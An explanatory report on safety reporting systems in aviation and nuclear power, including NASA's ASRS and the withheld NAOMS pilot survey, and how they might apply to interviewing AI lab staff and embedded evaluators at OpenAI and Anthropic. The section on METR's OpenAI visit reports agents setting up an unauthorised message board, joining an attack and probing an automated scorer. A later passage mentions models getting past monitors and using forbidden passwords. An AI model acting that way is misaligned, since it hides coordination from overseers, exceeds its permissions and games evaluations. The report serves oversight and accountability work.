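Feynman also met technicians at the Kennedy Space Center who had noticed many problems but had to report them in writing, and many of the technicians didn't know how to write a good memo. Aviation has a reporting system that addresses this difficulty by having staff phone people back about their reports.

The system grew out of the December 1974 crash of TWA Flight 514, which hit a mountain near Washington's Dulles Airport after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

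The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. It recognised that its power to punish people would discourage them from using the programme, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, so it asked NASA to run it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and a presentation by NASA (2021) describe the main steps:

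1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else describes an incident on an online or paper form. Airlines can also forward reports that their staff have filed internally.
2. Two expert analysts read each report within three to five days. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.
3. If anything is unclear, NASA can contact the reporter using the details on a separate identification strip.
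4. NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it to the reporter as a receipt and keeps no copy.
5. Analysts remove names, airlines and revealing flight details, and combine reports about the same event.
6. NASA alerts organisations that could fix urgent hazards, and publishes selected reports in a newsletter and a public database.

An ordinary report is therefore confidential at first and becomes anonymous once NASA returns the strip. After that, NASA has no name to give to a court or an employer. The FAA wrote in 2021 that confidentiality had never been breached under NASA's management.

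The receipt also gives the reporter limited immunity. The FAA can still record a violation it learns of from another source, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they can prove they reported it to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must also have had no recorded violations in the previous five years.

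NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts. It now usually gets over 10,000 reports a month. In June 2026 it received 11,992, nearly half of them from airline pilots, and issued 35 alerts, according to NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026). Processing the reports costs only about $3 million a year.

NASA says the system contributed to several safety improvements, including the 1981 rule against non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical phases of flight. But the system can't force anyone to act on a warning. In the August 2026 newsletter, a controller begged "any entity that cares about safety" to review an approach to Teterboro Airport in New Jersey, and wrote that controllers had been complaining about it for years.

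### Why 10,000 reports a month can't give a rate

As with company hotlines, a higher count of ASRS reports does not necessarily mean that more went wrong, because nobody knows what share of incidents people report. The June 2026 total was 36 per cent higher than February's, but there may have been more flights or more people willing to report. The total also depends on the airlines' computer systems. In its 2025 *Supporting Statement*, NASA expected about 126,000 aviation reports a year, 85 per cent of them forwarded by airlines. If another large airline started forwarding its reports, the count would jump even if nothing about its flying had changed.

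The FAA advises against using reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System to estimate distributions or trends. It warns that some people may file a report to reduce their own blame after breaking a rule, while others have never heard of the system. NASA also does not verify the reports. They are much better for finding hazards, because if a handful of pilots describe the same confusing approach, that is enough reason to check the chart.

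### The pilot survey that NASA withheld

In 1997 NASA began developing the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS), a survey that could provide the missing rates. NASA's contractors interviewed 29,000 pilots between April 2001 and December 2004, according to SpaceNews. They telephoned pilots and asked about their experiences over a fixed recent period, settling on 60 days after trying periods of 30 to 90, according to AeroSafety World's *Sample Case* (2009).

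Trained interviewers phoned pilots, and 81 per cent of those they contacted took part. When the researchers invited 1,000 pilots from the same pool to answer online, only 128 did, about a sixth of the phone response rate. The interviewers had to know whom they were calling, however, so frightened lab employees might prefer an online survey.

Suppose such a survey found that 1,000 randomly chosen airline pilots each flew 100 hours in 60 days and reported 50 bird strikes in total. The rate is one strike per 2,000 hours. To estimate the national total, an analyst would multiply this rate by the hours that aircraft flew. Using the hours that pilots flew would count most strikes twice, because an airliner normally has two pilots. Overcounting could be worse at a lab, where 40 employees might all report the same monitoring failure.

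The Associated Press requested the survey results under the Freedom of Information Act, but NASA refused, partly because it feared damaging public confidence in airlines and hurting their business. In October 2007 the AP reported the refusal and, citing an unnamed person familiar with the results, said that bird strikes, near mid-air collisions and runway incursions were at least twice as common in the survey as in other government data. NASA's Office of Inspector General examined the episode in its *Final Memorandum on the Review of the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2008). By then NASA had published part of the data.

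NASA said it was also worried about the pilots' confidentiality. GAO shared that concern in *Aviation Safety* (2009), but pointed out that other agencies had found ways to release sensitive data to suitable researchers.

It remains unclear whether the official counts were too low or the survey's counts were too high. GAO considered the survey's design appropriate but found sampling problems that complicated the analysis. A National Research Council committee was more critical, concluding that nobody should use the data to estimate rates or trends, General Aviation News (2009) reported. Some of the pilots' answers were implausible.

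The sample was also unrepresentative, despite the high response rate. The researchers drew it from a public FAA register that pilots could opt out of. The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) records that the contractor couldn't find good telephone numbers for 9,480 of the 52,570 pilots (18 per cent). Even if 81 per cent of the others had taken part, the survey would have covered only about two-thirds of the pilots selected.

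The committee also criticised the questions. Some had vague definitions or no clear link to safety, and others asked for information that pilots would probably have had only after a technical analysis of the flight. The survey combined answers from very different parts of the industry so that nobody could separate them later. The committee found no evidence that the team had written a plan for analysing the data or checked early results for such problems. People running a lab survey could avoid these problems by testing the questions on a few dozen employees and drafting the results tables before sending out invitations.

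The survey had little visible effect on safety policy. In 2005 NASA handed it to the Air Line Pilots Association, a union, which replaced the phone calls with cheaper internet surveys.

The same agency had run ASRS for three decades without losing pilots' trust, but an ASRS report has the names removed and embarrasses hardly anyone. A high national rate of near-collisions could embarrass a whole industry. The organiser of a lab survey should therefore promise in advance to publish the results by a fixed date, whatever they are.

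### Surveys of pressure at Boeing and the FAA

The FAA lets some Boeing employees approve parts of the company's designs on its behalf. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 per cent were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The public learned of these results only in 2019, after a whistleblower gave the survey to a congressional committee investigating two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that had killed 346 people.

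The survey gave Boeing an early warning that people responsible for checking its aircraft were afraid to speak. The respondents were not predicting a crash, though, and the survey doesn't show that pressure caused either accident. Because Boeing ran the survey itself, sensitivity bias could make the 29 per cent an underestimate.

In an assessment completed in 2020, many FAA safety staff said that the agency's senior leaders cared too much about the business goals of the companies it regulated.

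The FAA and Congress took firm action only after the 737 MAX crashes. In 2020 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $1.25 million over pressure on Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf, and Congress made such interference illegal. Congress also ordered an expert review, which examined seven surveys and more than 250 interviews. In January 2024 a door panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. The next month the experts reported that some Boeing employees still hesitated to raise safety concerns for fear of retaliation. The FAA then gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan for fixing its quality problems.

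### Nuclear plants and differing professional opinions

A nuclear regulator can keep a reactor shut when staff seem afraid to report problems. In 1996 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered Northeast Utilities, where George Galatis had raised his concerns, to hire an independent team to oversee how it treated employees who reported problems at its Millstone plant. The team also interviewed those employees about whether they felt able to speak. The NRC did not allow any Millstone reactor to restart until 1998.

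The NRC took a similar approach at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid. When the plant restarted in 2004, the NRC required independent assessments every year for five years of the plant's safety culture (the shared attitudes and habits that determine how seriously people treat safety).

There is some evidence that these assessments track actual safety performance. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) analysed a survey of 2,876 workers at nearly all American nuclear plants. Plants with better safety-culture scores tended to perform better on safety measures at the time, but the link with later performance was weaker. The scores may therefore partly reflect problems employees already knew about, which would make them less useful for predicting new ones.

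The NRC also has a procedure that suits risk judgments unusually well, because its staff can use it without alleging that anyone broke a rule. An employee who disagrees with the agency's position on a safety issue can submit a differing professional opinion. A small panel of experts reviews it, and the employee can suggest candidates for one of the seats. The panel reports to a senior manager, who makes a decision and explains it in writing. The employee can appeal and ask the agency to make the documents public.

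The procedure sometimes changes policy, but slowly. In the early 1990s the NRC engineer Joram Hopenfeld warned that the agency was underestimating the danger from cracked tubes in steam generators. In 2001 a panel of the NRC's independent advisers found that some of his concerns had merit, and the agency added them to its work on steam generator tubes.

Michael Peck, a former NRC inspector at California's Diablo Canyon plant, was less successful. In 2013 he argued that the reactors should stay shut until their owner showed that they could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults as their licence required. The NRC disagreed with him about what the licence required and rejected his opinion and then his appeal, but it had to explain why.

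OpenAI's published policy promises employees less, since it doesn't require anyone to answer their arguments in writing. A lab could adopt the NRC's procedure without a new law. But its managers would still make the final decision, and employees would have to sign their opinions, so staff who are afraid to do so would need another channel.

### Would a near-miss system work for AI labs?

Several organisations have proposed an AI equivalent of ASRS. ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) recommends a voluntary national hub that would let users reveal their identity only to its staff. ARI argues that because existing databases lack legal guarantees of confidentiality, they mostly collect incidents that have already been in the news. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could manage such a hub.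 Tsipursky wants Australia to create a register of AI near misses, beginning with government agencies and high-impact systems.

Other proposals are less like ASRS. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would make reporting compulsory, but only for incidents that happen after a model is deployed. It could therefore miss failures during internal tests, which lab employees are best placed to see. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses nine case studies from safety-critical industries to consider when a regulator should run the system and when reporting should be voluntary.

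The Linux Foundation has proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, mainly for security incidents. In CircleID's *SAFE for Whom*, a pilot who has used the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) compares it with the proposed exchange. The pilot trusted ASRS because the report went to an institution with no power to punish and no commercial stake, and argues that people volunteer problems only if they believe doing so will make things safer, including for themselves.

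AI labs do not yet have a neutral host like NASA. The EU's AI Office accepts anonymous reports, but it also enforces the law, as the FAA does. NIST would be a better fit because it cannot fine labs, although it is part of the Commerce Department, which enforces export controls on advanced AI chips.

Limited immunity would be harder to copy. The FAA can offer it because it licenses pilots and can choose not to punish them. Nobody licenses AI researchers, who have more to fear from their employers than from a regulator. Congress would have to override NDAs for reports to the hub and bar labs from punishing the people who send them. It could also keep the ten-day deadline, which encourages people to report while they still remember the details, and withhold protection for deliberate misconduct.

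Labs also have fewer shared interests than airlines do. Pilots can die in the crashes they fail to prevent, and an accident at one airline frightens other airlines' customers. An AI disaster would hurt every lab too, but a lab that describes a failed test may help its rivals or delay its own release. Labs might share failures more readily if every lab had to, because no lab would be alone in losing time or secrets.

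People in aviation also learn from recurring events. Thousands of crews fly the same approaches, so lessons from one crew's near miss can prevent another's crash. Some AI failures are also frequent enough to study, such as a model getting past its monitor or using a password it was not supposed to have. It is less certain that a catastrophe would have the same causes as these smaller failures.

Removing names from AI lab reports may not hide much, because only a few companies train the most capable models. Describing an unusual test may identify the company, and perhaps a team of ten within it. In aviation, ASRS analysts can replace an airport's name with "ZZZ", and the incident could still have happened in hundreds of places. A hub could combine similar incidents from different labs and delay publication for several months, but that delay would be too long for urgent warnings.

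ASRS collects accounts of events, not estimates of future danger. A reporting form for AI lab employees could also include the question, "How likely is a similar failure to cause serious harm in the next year?" The answers would help analysts decide which reports to read first. But they could not replace a survey of the whole staff, because employees who had just seen a failure would probably be more worried than their colleagues.

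## Interviews by outside assessors, boards and regulators

An outside assessor working in a lab can choose whom to question and check their answers, whereas an incident hub has to wait for employees to write in. If an engineer puts the chance that the next model causes a catastrophe at 15 per cent, the assessor can ask what the estimate is based on, read the test log the engineer mentions, and return the next day to ask why the estimate isn't 5 per cent.

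Employees have to trust the assessor, who knows their names, and consider the lab, which usually decides what the assessor may see and publish.

### Running a protected interview

A lab that picks the interviewees can leave out the people it expects to complain. Drawing names at random from the full staff list prevents this, provided the assessor talks to enough people. If a tenth of staff hold some view, nine random interviews have a 39 per cent chance of missing all of them, while thirty have a 4 per cent chance. A random draw also gives employees some protection, because asking to see the assessor may mark someone as a critic, while colleagues can't infer anything from a random selection.

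Managers should not sit in on the interviews. Feynman asked for this at Marshall but did not get it. Company lawyers should stay out too, because they represent the lab. When American company lawyers question staff, they normally warn them that the company can later disclose what they say to others. Employees who want support can bring their own adviser. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, lets each witness bring one representative, who may not argue for the witness's employer.

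An audio recording settles disputes about what an employee said, but anyone who later obtains the file could recognize the voice. Written notes under a code number are safer, and the employee can correct them before the interview ends. The assessor needs the list matching names to code numbers only until the follow-up questions are over, and can then destroy it, much as NASA returns its identification strips.

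Combining the answers can hide disagreement. If 20 of 30 interviewees put the risk at 2 per cent and the other 10 put it at 40 per cent, the mean is about 15 per cent, which nobody believes, and the median is 2 per cent, which hides the higher estimate given by a third of the group. Reporting that staff "generally consider the risk low" would be accurate but badly misleading.

The lab then reads the draft. It has good reason to correct errors and remove secrets, but it can also use the review to soften the findings. An assessor can make this harder by finalizing the tally of answers before the lab sees anything.

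### Six days inside OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt work on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how an automated scorer would grade their hacking tasks. Apollo Research argues for wider access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It also argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

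OpenAI first supplied a selective set of about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. METR pointed out gaps, and OpenAI eventually provided a broader, overlapping set of 1,196. METR checked the coverage by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the record behind each one. An assessor could apply the same check to staff interviews by asking for the whole staff list, not just the names a manager suggests.

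The team also spoke in some depth with nine researchers. Several of them said the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, before the period METR had agreed to examine. OpenAI had also disclosed this in a conference talk, but the example shows that assessors can use interviews to learn about events outside the files they are reviewing.

METR asked to meet researchers who were investigating the incident, and questioned them about the agents and the data rather than about their risk judgments. OpenAI set the dates, and the two organisations agreed on seven questions. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and how the behaviour arose in training. METR therefore could not examine whether executives had disregarded the two employees who reportedly warned them about poor monitoring months earlier.

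OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. METR's private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic and cited the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI that month. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes Amodei's pledge and answers the title question with "No".

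Anthropic announced the first results in October. Six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto METR's reports. METR staff wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) from a single internal document, under older terms that allowed Anthropic to veto it. Anthropic made no redactions to that review.

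The new access soon revealed that Anthropic's private account differed from its public one. In August the company had announced that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the assessors agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

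Readers had to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR employees who went to OpenAI, had warned in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on "opaque judgment". An assessor's opinion may be more independent than the company's, but readers can't check it without the evidence.

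OpenAI's programme followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). Transluce's staff get six weeks. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

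| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access to employees | Six people work in the company's offices with employee-like access | Discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work under review |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, but Transluce can't report results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information, and METR can disclose that it did | OpenAI can request redactions, and Apollo and Transluce can explain how these affected their conclusions |
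| Funding | METR's policy is to refuse payment but accept free use of models | Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Staff opinions | Not the stated purpose | Not the stated purpose, and Apollo faces a limit on publishing what staff say |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This limit is defensible for facts. If an engineer says that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can look for the logs, and a formal statement from OpenAI would be stronger evidence than one person's memory. The limit matters most for risk judgments, because no log can confirm that an engineer sincerely puts the risk at 15 per cent. Read literally, the terms mean OpenAI would have to attest to its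 own employee's estimate before Apollo could publish it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal but not the estimate.

### The labs' reasons

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information could help malicious actors and that other details, such as computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. The company said its November redactions removed material that "could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, secrecy serves safety as well as Anthropic's business. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which makes sense when the problem is a security hole.

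There are also reasons to be selective about assessors. The people Transluce sends need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and should hold no equity in the company they assess.

These are good reasons to hide a training method or turn away a competitor's friend, but they seem much weaker as reasons to hide that 12 out of 30 employees consider a launch reckless.

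### Examiners and investigators with legal powers

A bank can't ask its examiners to leave. In the United States, examiners of national banks can also question officers under oath, and the NTSB can subpoena testimony and documents. METR has no such powers, and Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has.

A legal demand can help someone who already wants to talk. A private contract generally can't excuse a witness from testifying, and the witness can tell colleagues they had no choice. This protection is imperfect. Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, had signed a confidentiality agreement and was under a Kentucky court order to keep quiet when he testified under subpoena in Mississippi's lawsuit against the industry in 1995. The company sued him and dropped the case only as part of a wider settlement in 1997.

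Being compelled to testify also makes people careful. Lying to a federal investigator is a crime, so lawyers tell witnesses to answer only the question asked. An engineer who puts a risk at "15 per cent" on the record may give evidence to whoever next sues the lab for ignoring a known danger. Saying "I never calculated a probability" is safer, and may be true. American law reduces this worry for accident investigations by keeping the reports of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) out of lawsuits for damages. But the NTSB often publishes interview transcripts, so a witness's employer can read them.

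Bank examiners' findings are mostly secret, and examiners may not use the legal powers they have. Carmen Segarra, whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York assigned to examine Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded colleagues who seemed reluctant to challenge the bank. She said the Fed dismissed her in 2012 for refusing to change a critical finding. The Fed denied this, and a judge threw out her lawsuit.

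Nobody has comparable standing powers over AI labs. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and access to models, but the AI Act does not clearly let it interview staff. A congressional committee can issue subpoenas, but the twenty House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI could not issue them as individual members.

A board can order managers to cooperate, so it doesn't need a subpoena. After OpenAI's directors briefly removed Altman in 2023, a later board had the law firm WilmerHale investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, but OpenAI published only a summary. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so its members should see details the public can't, though they can choose whether to act on them.

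### Why assessors and staff may hold back

METR was unusually open about its own incentives when investigating at OpenAI. Its investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They wrote that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stood by their substantive conclusions. Assessors who don't mention this pressure are probably affected by it at least as much.

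Personal ties add to the pressure. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Money can also be involved. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Assessors may also want jobs at a lab later. Balesni, for example, moved from Apollo to OpenAI. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods".

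Since the autumn dismissals, OpenAI staff may not know how frank they can be with the next assessor. Korbak and colleagues asked the company to specify how employees may work with outside safety groups.

Anthropic gave METR's team company equipment, and OpenAI is supplying devices to Transluce. This keeps confidential information inside the company, but if an interview is arranged through the company's calendar or chat system, the employer also has a record of who talked to the assessors.

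Members of small teams are as hard to keep anonymous in interviews as in surveys. If a report attributes a 40 per cent risk estimate to "a monitoring specialist" and the lab has six of them, their manager will probably guess which one gave it.

### A minimum protocol

An assessor could collect staff judgments without full employee-like access. At a lab with several hundred researchers, the arrangement might look like this:

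1. The assessor draws 60 names at random from the full research staff list. The lab promises in writing not to ask who took part or what they said.
2. Interviews take place away from company premises, equipment and calendars. Nobody from the company attends, but employees can bring an adviser of their own.
3. Everyone answers the same questions in the same order and writes down a probability for a defined event before any discussion.
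4. The assessor asks follow-up questions and checks the evidence where possible, but keeps these answers out of the tally.
5. An independent third party receives the tally before the lab sees the draft. The lab can then redact technical secrets, but not the numbers.
6. The published report gives the number of people who refused, the spread of answers in broad brackets, and a description of every important redaction.

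The fixed questions should also cover employees' past safety concerns and whether they think executives have overlooked any evidence. The follow-up questions justify the effort of arranging access, because an interviewee who mentions a failed test can show the assessor where to find it.

Readers can calculate the same bounds as for a survey if the interviewers report how many people refused. If 45 of the 60 agree to talk and 18 of those 45 put the risk above 10 per cent, between 30 and 55 per cent of the sample hold that view, depending on what the 15 who refused think.

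A lab could agree to all this without a new law. At OpenAI, the attestation rule would need an exception for totals, so that an assessor could publish how many employees hold a view without asking the company to vouch for it.
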